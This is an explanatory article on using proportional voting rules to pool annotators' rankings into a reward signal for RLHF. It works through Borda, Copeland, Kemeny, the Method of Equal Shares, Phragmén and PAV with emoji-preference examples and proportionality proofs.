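# Proportional voting rules for pooling annotators' rankings into one reward signal

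## How many rankings become one reward, and how a minority drops out

Proportional voting rules combine votes so that each group's influence on the outcome roughly matches its size. Many countries elect their parliaments this way, so a party with 40% of the vote gets about 40% of the seats. Researchers in computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting procedures, have worked on such rules formally since about 2015. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters (2024) proposed using them in training language models.

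Developers train language models partly on people's judgements about which answers are better. People disagree, but training requires one score per answer, and the usual ways of combining these judgements let the larger group win nearly every time. A proportional rule would give the smaller group influence that matches its size.

### From comparisons to a reward

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of human writing, so it can continue almost any text, useful or harmful. Developers then collect prompts, sample several answers to each, and ask annotators, or raters, to pick the better of two answers or rank a handful. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the next steps. If several raters judged the same answers, the developers merge their judgements, for instance by majority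 rule. They train a reward model on the rankings to give any answer a single score, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The result is the policy, the trained language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

Developers usually get from comparisons to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write *r(y)* for the score of answer *y*. The model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring *y* to *y′* depends only on the difference of the two scores:

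$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The last step has a formula too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set it out as a trade-off: the policy should earn a high expected reward but pay a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. In the ideal case the solution is

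$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, π_base is the starting model and β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward.

### The emoji example

Peters gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of raters strongly dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. For each prompt, the raters choose between an answer with emojis and one without, and the developers record only the majority's choice. The 60% win on every prompt, so all of the recorded labels oppose emojis, although only 60% of the raters do. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce raters' votes to a single majority label in this way before fitting the reward model.

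In a version with three answers, one has no emoji, one has a single emoji and one has many. The larger group, with weight 0.6, ranks them none, one, many. The smaller group, with weight 0.4, ranks them in the reverse order. These two weighted rankings form the profile, which is the collection of all input rankings and their weights. The weights add up to one. A group's weight may be its share of the raters, or the developers may set it on other grounds.

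The Borda score of an answer is the weighted number of rivals it beats, summed over the rankings in the profile.

| Answer | From the 60% | From the 40% | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emoji | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 1.2 |
| One emoji | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Many emojis | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.8 |

Sorting by Borda score gives none, one, many, which is exactly the larger group's ranking. With *m* answers and two exactly opposed groups, the answer that the larger group (weight *w*) ranks *k*-th scores *w(m − k) + (1 − w)(k − 1)*. That score falls by 2*w* − 1 with each step down the larger group's list, so any *w* above one half reproduces the list in full, whether the majority is 51%, 60% or 99%. The Borda count is majoritarian in the sense that its output follows the larger of two opposed groups entirely.

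Pairwise agreement and entitlement make the complaint measurable. The pairwise agreement of two rankings is the number of pairs of answers that both order the same way. Three answers make three pairs, and the Borda outcome agrees with the larger group on all three and with the smaller group on none. A group's entitlement is the share of pairs, or of decisions, that the outcome should settle its way, and it equals the group's share of the total weight. The emoji lovers are entitled to 40% of three pairs, or 1.2 pairs. No ranking can match this exactly, because agreement is counted in whole pairs. The ranking "one, none, many" comes close, agreeing with the smaller group on one pair and with the larger group on two.

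### Where the minority's share goes

Developers could skip the majority vote and train the reward model on every comparison, so that its scores still reflect the 40% minority. For two answers that differ only in emojis, the Bradley–Terry fit scores the plain answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or only about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

Training a policy to maximise that reward can erase the split. If the starting model uses emojis half the time, then by the formula above, training multiplies the odds of a plain answer by 1.5 to the power β. When β is 1, the policy writes plain answers 60% of the time, which happens to match the raters' split. That share rises to 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10. Halpern and colleagues warn that under strong optimisation even a small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability.

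Collecting more data does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the 0.41 gap more precise. In the limiting case that Halpern and colleagues describe, with infinitely many comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score, the fitted rewards rank answers exactly as Borda scores would.

The Bradley–Terry model has no term for who is choosing. It gives each answer one score and attributes every departure from the scores to chance. Suppose that in one pool of raters, each rater is nearly indifferent and picks the plain answer 60% of the time, while in another pool, 60% of the raters always pick the plain answer and 40% never do. Both pools produce the same win rates and therefore the same reward model, so the consistent preference of the 40% is treated as random error.

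Adding raters is the usual way to correct for careless labelling, but when the majority decides each label, it also removes most of the little influence the minority had. If developers draw three raters at random for each prompt, the emoji lovers are in the majority by chance on about 35% of prompts. With eleven raters, that falls to about 25%, and with 101 raters, to about 2%.

Treating annotators' disagreement as noise is sometimes right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the assumptions built into the standard procedure, including that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree, and argues that some responses carry no signal because the rater had no preference to report. Coyne distinguishes raters who stand in for the developers, applying the developers' standards to cases the developers have no time for, from raters who represent a wider public.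 Disagreement among the first kind is plausibly error, but disagreement among the second may be what the developers set out to learn. The case for proportional rules depends on raters representing the public.

### How much raters disagree

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) collected agreement rates from three RLHF papers published between 2020 and 2022. Annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Casper and colleagues objected that current techniques model such differences as noise, so that "the majority wins" whenever preferences differ, possibly at the expense of under-represented groups. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that most RLHF work in the same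 period assumed that people's preferences are fairly homogeneous and that one reward model can represent them. Their alternatives included separate reward models for individuals or clusters of users, which avoid the pooling problem but give up the single reward.

An agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across prompts. Two raters drawn at random from the emoji pool agree on 52% of prompts, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. The rate would be 63% if every pair of answers split the raters about 75 to 25, and 77% if every pair split them about 87 to 13. But the same averages could come from many pairs on which nearly everyone agrees and a few on which the pool splits evenly.

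In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) later tried to isolate the real conflicts in HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 answer pairs with three to five annotators each, by setting aside the cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent. Annotators still disagreed about the better answer on 24% of the pairs.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers and experts as groups, using MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. Jha kept the 2,885 pairs on which the raters within each group agreed, so that no tie-breaking rule could affect the count. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats 9.2% as a floor because the selection favours easy pairs. Across the full dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1%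 of the time. Sorting raters into experts and crowdworkers therefore captures only part of the disagreement, and some of the gap between the two groups may reflect a difference in skill.

Preferences also differ between demographic groups, more by age than by politics or ethnicity. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk with pairs of models drawn from a set of 28. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55.

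In a small Malaysian study, *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked instead which answers people find acceptable. For each of 107 prompts, three participants accepted or rejected each of three answers. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were accepted by at least two of the three participants, and picking a single winner discards the other accepted answers. The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each acceptance had been independent with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study does show that raters often find their second choice acceptable too, which a forced choice between answers hides.

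Some preferences drop out before anyone votes, because a voting rule can only pick from the answers annotators are given. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely within each country. The language models they tested were much more alike. When a model produced four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

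None of these numbers measures how much of the disagreement leaves the same people on the losing side from prompt to prompt. Researchers need many judgements from each rater and many raters on each prompt to measure that. Two widely used open datasets, Anthropic's HH and PRISM, have one annotator per prompt. The dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, and a median of 67 comparisons per annotator.

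### Pooling one prompt at a time

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, wanted developers to choose the pooling rule openly. In the simplest form of their proposal, a jury of raters ranks the answers to each prompt, a voting rule merges the jury's rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. They left the voting rule open, and the choice can change the winner. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C. The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, elects A, and ranked pairs elects B.

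Peters pointed out that this step does not solve the problem Casper and colleagues had raised. The rule merges the rankings for each prompt separately, with no record of whose preferences lost on earlier prompts. When the emoji raters are included, standard voting rules choose what the 60% prefer on every prompt. Peters proposes tracking each rater across prompts and giving more weight to those who have often lost. Emojis should then win on about 40% of prompts. This requires data that link each judgement to the person who made it.

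The objection is strongest when each prompt has only two answers, because if two groups disagree about which is better, the ranking can match only one of them. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so a ranking of ten can match each group on some pairs. Proportionality can therefore be required across prompts, by tracking raters from one prompt to the next, or in three other places.

- **Across prompts.** The emoji lovers get their way on about 40% of prompts. The Method of Equal Shares, which gives voters budgets to spend on the decisions they care about, works at this level.
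- **Within a ranking.** On every prompt, the merged ranking orders about 40% of the pairs as the emoji lovers would.
- **In the scoring function.** Each rater's taste becomes a list of weights on features of an answer, such as its length or its emojis. The developers settle on one list for all prompts, and the comparisons it produces should match each group's own comparisons in line with the group's size.
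- **In the policy.** The requirement falls on the finished model, which should give the emoji lovers' favourite answer about 40% of the time, whatever the reward looks like.

Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee the others. Suppose a proportional rule chooses the answer with emojis for 40% of prompts, and nothing in the prompts indicates which ones. A Bradley–Terry model fit to those labels gives the plain answer the same lead of 0.41 as before, and a policy trained hard on that reward drops the emojis again. Peters noted in 2024 that proportionality might be lost when developers fit the reward model or during the reinforcement learning that follows.

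## The case for Borda-type pooling

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that training a reward model on every comparison, without first merging the raters' votes, in effect applies the Borda count. A proportional rule therefore has to improve on a method that standard training already applies with no extra work and that has advantages of its own.

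### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Take one prompt with several answers, and let *p(a, c)* be the weighted share of raters who prefer answer *a* to answer *c*. Adding *p(a, c)* over all rivals *c* gives the Borda score *B(a)*. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, no small change in any one reward *r* makes the recorded choices more probable, which gives one equation for each answer:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c) = B(a), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

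The left side is the expected number of rivals that *a* beats under the model, and the right side is the average number it actually beat across raters. Adding one half to both sides, as though each answer also tied with itself, turns the left side into *G(r(a))*, where *G(t)* is the sum of *σ(t − r(c))* over all the answers, including *a*. *G* is the same for every answer and rises with *t*, so the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

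In the emoji example with three answers, the best fit assigns rewards of about 0.27 to no emoji, 0 to one emoji and −0.27 to many emojis. The model then predicts that the answer with no emoji beats the one-emoji answer 57% of the time and the many-emoji answer 63% of the time. The true rate is 60% for both, so each prediction is slightly wrong, but the two add up to the correct total of 1.2.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible reward model, and that raters see every pair equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps them finite when one answer wins every comparison. The penalty just adds a rising term to *G*, so the argument still holds.

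It matters more that raters compare every pair equally often. Suppose the 40% like one emoji best, then many, then none, while the 60% still rank none, one, many. The Borda scores are 1.4 for one emoji, 1.2 for none and 0.4 for many. One emoji comes first, partly because it beats many every time. If raters see that pair less than a third as often as each of the others, the fitted reward puts no emoji first. Developers can avoid this within a prompt by asking raters to rank whole sets, since a ranking covers every pair in the set once. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time in 2022, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*.

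### What Borda gets right

The single emoji wins because Borda uses whole rankings. Counting only first choices would elect the plain answer with 60%, but every rater places the single emoji first or second, and Borda gives points for both positions. The resulting ranking, "one, none, many", agrees with each group on two of the three pairs.

An answer's score is linear in the groups' weights. Each group contributes its weight multiplied by the average number of rivals that its members place below the answer. Anyone who knows these averages can work out by hand how changing a group's weight would affect every score. The final order, however, can change abruptly. If two groups have exactly opposite rankings, the order stays the same until the balance of weight crosses 50%, and then it reverses.

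Borda also puts all raters on the same scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile in the raters' own orderings, so raters cannot gain influence by feeling more strongly than others. In their hypothetical example of the harm this can do, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The trained chatbot mentions the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money. Averaging the strength of people's preferences would keep the grants in the chatbot's answers, though Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

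No method that uses only comparisons can fully fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every such method orders average utilities wrongly for some population, even with unlimited data. They also show that Borda orders answers by average utility when raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition fails when some answers are divisive and others are not. In a synthetic experiment, they made the options with the highest average utility worth a great deal to half the population and nothing to the rest. The fitted rewards stayed close to the Borda scores, which place those options near the middle.

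One proposed remedy keeps the pooled data but predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One test used comparisons that raters had made by two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a model into giving one. Using a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring answers this way lets a minority with strong objections lower an answer's score, but it doesn't give that minority a share of the decisions.

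### Tolerance of prediction errors

Borda also works well when a model has to predict people's rankings. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* for a non-profit that had to decide which organisation should receive each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each answered roughly 100 questions comparing two possible recipients. The researchers trained a separate model of each person to predict how that person would rank hundreds of recipients whenever a donation arrived. The models ordered about 90% of pairs correctly. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings, using group weights set by the stakeholders.

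Kahng and colleagues asked which rules would give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. They assumed that each voter *i* has a true ranking *σ\*ᵢ* of their own, and that the prediction *σᵢ* comes from a Mallows model centred on it:

$$\Pr[\sigma_i \mid \sigma_i^{*}] \propto \phi^{\,d(\sigma_i,\sigma_i^{*})}$$

Here *d* is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, and *φ* lies between 0 and 1. Predictions are almost perfect when *φ* is near 0 and random when it is 1. At *φ* = 0.5, the prediction swaps two neighbouring answers a third of the time but rarely swaps answers that are far apart.

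Their main theorem shows that Borda puts two options in the right order with probability at least 1 − *εⁿ* if the options' true Borda scores, averaged over *n* voters, differ by at least 2*s* and *s* is large enough. The chance of a mistake therefore shrinks exponentially as voters are added. The required *s* depends on the predictor's accuracy and grows like *κ* log *κ*, where *κ* is the distance in the true ranking between the options on which that accuracy was measured. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the error rate fell rapidly as the gap in scores widened, at every noise level tested.

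Rules that follow pairwise majorities have no such protection. Suppose 60% of voters rank *x\** first and *x₁* second among ten options, while 40% rank *x₁* first and *x\** last. At *φ* = 0.5, the predictions swap *x\** and *x₁* for a third of the first group and almost none of the second. Predicted support for *x\** over *x₁* is then about 40% instead of 60%, so the predicted majority is wrong however many voters there are. Kahng and colleagues use a profile of this shape in their proof. But Borda is stable here partly because it never favoured *x\**. On the true rankings, *x₁* already has an average Borda score of 8.4, against 5.4 for *x\**. Kahng and colleagues also caution that their results for the two kinds of rule are not directly comparable.

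The theorem also has limits that matter for minorities. The proof assumes that voters' errors are independent, which would fail if one shared model made the same errors for a whole group. When two groups are exactly opposed and split 60 to 40, neighbouring answers differ by only 0.2 points per voter, so the bound helps only if the predictions are almost perfect. And if the true Borda result gives a minority nothing, a robust method will reliably give it nothing too.

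### When a minority gains and when it doesn't

If two groups with weights 0.6 and 0.4 rank five answers in exactly opposite orders, the answers' Borda scores, in the larger group's order, are 2.4, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6. Borda therefore returns the larger group's ranking, which matches the smaller group's on none of the 10 pairs, although the smaller group's proportional share is 4.

Suppose the larger group still ranks the answers *x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅*, but the smaller group ranks them *x₄, x₅, x₁, x₃, x₂*.

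| Answer | From the 60% | From the 40% | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x₁* | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 3.2 |
| *x₂* | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 | 1.8 |
| *x₃* | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 1.6 |
| *x₄* | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 2.2 |
| *x₅* | 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 1.2 |

The result is *x₁, x₄, x₂, x₃, x₅*. It agrees with the smaller group on 5 pairs and with the larger group on 8, more than their respective entitlements of 4 and 6.

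The group sizes are the same in both examples, so the results differ because of how far apart each group places the answers they disagree about. Suppose the larger group ranks *a* above *b* by *g* places, and the smaller group ranks *b* above *a* by *h* places. Borda ranks *b* above *a* when 0.4*h* > 0.6*g*, or *h* > 1.5*g*. When the rankings are exactly opposite, *g* and *h* are always equal, so the smaller group never wins. In the second example, the smaller group wins on two pairs. It ranks *x₄* four places above *x₂*, while the larger group ranks *x₂* two places above *x₄*. It also ranks *x₄* three places above *x₃*, while the larger group ranks *x₃* one place above *x₄*.

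Everybody agreed on the other three pairs in the smaller group's total. The group won two of the seven disputed pairs, less than its 40% share of 2.8. So Borda met the entitlement only because the two groups agreed on some pairs.

Even those two wins depend on which answers the developers sampled. If they remove *x₁* and *x₅*, the groups rank the remaining three answers in exactly opposite orders, and *x₄* drops from first of the three to last. Proportional Sequential Borda is one attempt to make the minority's share depend less on the sample. After ranking an answer, it reduces the voting weight of that answer's supporters.

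Because distance counts, raters can also gain by exaggerating it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators whose data goes into a Bradley–Terry fit have the same incentive to misreport as voters under Borda. In the original emoji example, Borda puts the plain answer first. If the 40% report "one, many, none" instead of their true ranking, "many, one, none", the single emoji comes first. The 60% can respond by reporting "none, many, one", which returns the plain answer to first place.

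### The demand for more majority rule

Much of the social-choice criticism of standard training makes the opposite objection, that Borda strays from the majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists Borda-like training's departures from majority opinion as failures. For example, such training can pass over a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head-to-head. The compromise on a single emoji was a failure in this sense, because 60% of the raters preferred the plain answer to each of its rivals.

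In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested reward learning against two requirements. Pareto optimality requires the reward to score *a* above *b* if every rater prefers *a* to *b*. If the majority's choices on all the pairs fit together into one ranking, pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to reproduce it. If each answer can have any score, a Bradley–Terry fit meets the first requirement but not the second, because it ranks answers in the same order as Borda count.

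Ge and colleagues showed that the fit can violate both in a more restricted model, where the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. In their counterexample, two groups disagree about three widely separated answers, each with a near-copy. Everybody prefers one of the copies to its original, but the two have almost the same features, so this comparison hardly affects the fit. The disputed comparisons determine the feature weights, which put the original above the copy.

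Their alternative uses the Copeland score, the number of rivals an answer beats by majority vote. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it chooses the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of feature weights could place there without overriding a unanimous preference. This rule meets both requirements, provided each rater's ranking also comes from a weighted sum of the features.

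Neither requirement protects a minority in a dispute. Pareto optimality covers only the pairs on which all raters already agree. Pairwise majority consistency is worse for the minority, because when raters with identical rankings hold more than half the weight, their ranking must be the result, whatever the others submit. In the five-answer example with some shared tastes, a rule that meets this requirement returns *x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅*. The smaller group then agrees with that ranking on only the three undisputed pairs, fewer than the four it is entitled to and the five it gets from Borda.

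Xiao and colleagues used the same majority criteria to defend standard training. They observed that developers often pay for only one label per comparison, which makes every recorded win rate 0 or 1. An answer's Borda score is then its number of wins, which is also its Copeland score. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model recovers it. An answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward, even if the other labels are inconsistent.

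The "majority" in this result is a single rater. When the two opposed emoji groups rank three answers and a different rater is chosen at random for each pair, the labels form the larger group's full ranking on 22% of prompts and the smaller group's on 6%. The minority keeps some influence by chance, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. This chance variation also averages out when the reward model has to generalise across prompts that don't indicate who labelled them.

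For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training only on the majority's choice, which makes the fitted rewards follow Copeland. On complete rankings, this method satisfies Pareto optimality and all the majority criteria they consider. It also removes the compromises that Borda sometimes finds, and the single emoji loses to the plain answer. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a model producing only the majority's winner would ignore a 40% minority entirely, and they propose a separate standard for the model's distribution of answers. Ordinary RLHF fails that standard.

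In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) treat choosing a voting rule as choosing a loss function, the quantity that training minimises. One of their loss functions approximates Copeland. Another approximates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the raters on the fewest pairs in total. This second loss is close to 1 for each comparison the reward gets wrong and close to 0 for each one it gets right, however large the margin. In synthetic tests with five to nine options and mixed populations, the Kemeny version always chose the Condorcet winner when there was one, while the Bradley–Terry loss often missed it.

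An and colleagues check requirements concerning unanimity, majorities and irrelevant options, none of which requires proportionality. If annotators split 60 to 40 between two rankings, Kemeny always returns the larger group's ranking, because it contradicts fewer annotators on each pair where the two rankings differ. Their approach shows that developers can change the voting rule and still use gradient-based training, but An and colleagues leave rules that elect several winners, the usual setting for proportional representation, to future work.

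Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, impose the requirements directly by adding a correction to each answer's weighted sum of features. They look for the smallest total correction that makes the reward agree with every unanimous pair and as many majority pairs as their method can reconcile. The corrections exist only for answers in the training data, so a second version also penalises violations by the weighted sum itself. On a dataset of real preferences, the second version produced 16.12% fewer violations than a Bradley–Terry fit. A lower count does not necessarily benefit a minority. In the five-answer example, Borda's two concessions, placing *x₄* above *x₂* and *x₃*, would count as two violations.

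Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, asked whether more flexible reward models or better data would solve the problem that Ge and colleagues found. Flexibility alone does not solve it, because Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. Better data can help. A fitted weighted sum respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all have the same length, but it still fails pairwise majority consistency.

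Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this second failure is a defect. When two groups want different feature weights, pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to use the larger group's weights exactly, and to switch to the other group's as soon as that group becomes the majority. They suggest that a blend would be preferable in many applications. The simplest blend averages the two groups' weights in proportion to group size.

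## Proportionality across prompts: the Method of Equal Shares

Blending two groups' feature weights applies the same compromise to every prompt. Peters proposes tracking raters from one prompt to the next and dividing up the prompts instead, with each prompt treated as a round of voting that has a single winning answer. The model comes from *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024), which studies long series of decisions by the same voters. In this model, raters approve any number of answers to a prompt, including none, rather than ranking them.

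One rule they tested is the Method of Equal Shares (MES), which Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020 for electing committees, under the name Rule X. Cities including Wieliczka in Poland, Aarau in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands have used it to let residents choose which local projects to fund.

### Buying decisions

With *n* raters and *T* prompts, the method works as follows.

1. Every rater starts with a budget of 1. Each decision costs *n/T*, so the raters together have exactly enough money for *T* decisions.
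2. For each answer *c* to the current prompt, find the smallest charge *ρ* at which its supporters can cover the price. Each supporter pays *ρ*, or their whole remaining budget *bᵢ* if that is less:

$$\sum_{i \text{ approves } c} \min(b_i, \rho) \;\geq\; \frac{n}{T}$$

3. The answer with the lowest charge wins, and its supporters pay.
4. Repeat for the next prompt. If no answer has supporters who can pay for it, stop and let another rule settle the remaining prompts.

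An answer with many supporters costs each of them little, so large groups win early. Winning uses up their money, and smaller groups can then outbid them.

Suppose ten raters, six against emojis and four in favour, each have a budget of 1 to spend across ten prompts. Each prompt has a plain answer and an emoji answer, and a decision costs 1. The six opponents can buy the plain answer for 1/6 each, while the four supporters would each pay 1/4 for the emoji answer. The plain answer therefore wins the first six prompts, which uses up the opponents' budgets. The supporters still have their full budgets and buy the emoji answer for the last four prompts at 1/4 each.

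The order of the prompts determines which raters get their way on which prompts. If coding questions come first and birthday messages last, the emojis go into the birthday messages, and reversing the list puts them in the code. No rater said where the emojis should go, yet a reward model could learn the pattern. Shuffling the prompts removes the pattern and leaves the allocation to chance.

The money doesn't always divide evenly. With seven prompts, a decision costs about 1.43. The opponents can afford four decisions and the supporters two, and neither side has enough left for the seventh. Chandak and colleagues suggest making any remaining decisions with a completion rule such as Sequential Phragmén.

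Peters also raises the problem that raters' judgements mix matters of taste, such as emoji use, with questions of fact, such as which response is correct. MES treats the two alike, so a group with leftover budget can use it to get a wrong answer selected as easily as a style it prefers.

### Two rules that divide the prompts differently

Sequential Phragmén adapts a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament. Raters have no budgets. Each starts with a load of 0, and every decision adds a total load of 1, which the rule spreads over the winning answer's supporters as evenly as their existing loads allow. If *xᵢ* is rater *i*'s current load, the rule computes for each answer *c*

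$$s_c = \min_{S} \frac{1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i}{|S|}$$

where *S* can be any group of the answer's supporters. The answer with the lowest *s* wins, and the members of the group that achieves the minimum now carry that load. Supporters who already carry more pay nothing.

In the emoji example, the first plain answer puts 1/6 on each of the six opponents. A second would raise that to 1/3, but an emoji answer would put only 1/4 on each of the four supporters, so the emoji answer wins the second prompt. If ties go to the plain answer, emojis win prompts 2, 5, 7 and 10. The totals are the same as under MES, but the wins are spread through the list, so sorting the prompts by topic does less damage. Chandak and colleagues call the rule online because it doesn't require the number of prompts, *T*, in advance. MES is semi-online because it requires *T* to set the price but doesn't require future votes.

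Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), based on an 1895 proposal by Thiele, needs every vote in advance. A rater who approves *u* of the winning answers contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*u* to the score, and PAV chooses the set of decisions with the highest total. Each further win for a rater adds less, which favours raters with few wins. Six plain answers and four emoji answers are again the best split, because changing one answer either way would lower the score. A seventh plain answer would add 6 × 1/7 but subtract 4 × 1/4 for the emoji supporters, and a fifth emoji answer would add 4 × 1/5 but subtract 6 × 1/6 for their opponents.

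Finding the best set is NP-hard, so computing it exactly can be impractical for large problems. A much faster local search starts from any set of decisions and changes one at a time, as long as each change raises the score by at least *n/T²*. Chandak and colleagues show that it stops after on the order of *T*² ln *T* changes and keeps PAV's proportionality guarantees. Having to wait for all the votes is a small burden in reward training, where developers often collect a whole batch of judgements before fitting the model.

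### Defining a fair share

The guarantees for these rules belong to the justified representation family of axioms. They apply to every group of raters, so developers don't have to decide beforehand which groups exist. A group is cohesive on a prompt if all its members approve at least one common answer. Let *S* be a group that is cohesive on *k* prompts, and let *ℓ* be *k*|*S*|/*n*, rounded down. A group with 40% of the raters that is cohesive on 50 prompts has *ℓ* = 20.

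- **Proportional justified representation (PJR)** requires at least *ℓ* winning answers to have the approval of some member of *S*, not necessarily the same member each time.
- **Extended justified representation (EJR)** requires at least one member of *S* to approve at least *ℓ* winning answers.
- **Weak PJR** and **Weak EJR** make the same demands, but only for groups that are cohesive on all *T* prompts.

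Plain justified representation (JR) requires only that a group with *ℓ* of at least 1 gets one decision that a member approves.

PJR can leave every member of a group with much less than the group's share. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, two of four raters both approve answer *a* on all eight prompts. The first also approves *b*, and the second *c*. Suppose *b* wins two prompts, *c* wins two others, and the remaining raters' choices win the last four. This satisfies PJR because the pair has four wins between them. But EJR rules it out because each of the two approves only two winners, when choosing *a* four times would have given them four each.

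The guarantee shrinks with *k* because a larger one can be impossible to meet. *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six raters and three prompts. On the first prompt, every pair of raters shares an answer that only those two approve. On the other two prompts, all six want different answers. A pair is a third of the raters, but no rule can guarantee every pair one of the three decisions. The first decision can satisfy at most two raters and the others at most one each, so at least two raters get nothing, and those two are also a pair. The definition guarantees a pair no decisions here, because the pair is cohesive on only one prompt and *ℓ* is 1 × 2/6, rounded down to 0.

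### Why MES satisfies Weak EJR

Chandak and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Let *p* = *n/T* be the price. Suppose a group *S* is cohesive on every prompt and has at least *ℓp* members, but no member approves more than *ℓ* − 1 winning answers.

1. When MES ends, some member of *S* has less than *p*/|*S*| left. If it ended early, the group as a whole had less than *p*, since otherwise it could have bought an answer that all its members approve. If it decided every prompt, the raters spent *Tp* = *n*, which is all their money.
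2. Because |*S*| is at least *ℓp*, this member has less than 1/*ℓ* left and has spent more than 1 − 1/*ℓ*. Raters pay only for answers they approve, so the money went on at most *ℓ* − 1 decisions, at an average of more than 1/*ℓ* each. (If *ℓ* is 1, the member has spent money on no decisions at all, which is already impossible.)
3. Consider the first decision for which any member of *S* paid more than 1/*ℓ*. Before it, each member had made at most *ℓ* − 1 payments of at most 1/*ℓ*, and so still had at least 1/*ℓ*.
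4. The group could therefore have bought its common answer at a charge of 1/*ℓ*, since |*S*|/*ℓ* is at least *p*. But MES chose an answer with a higher charge, which contradicts step 3 of the method.

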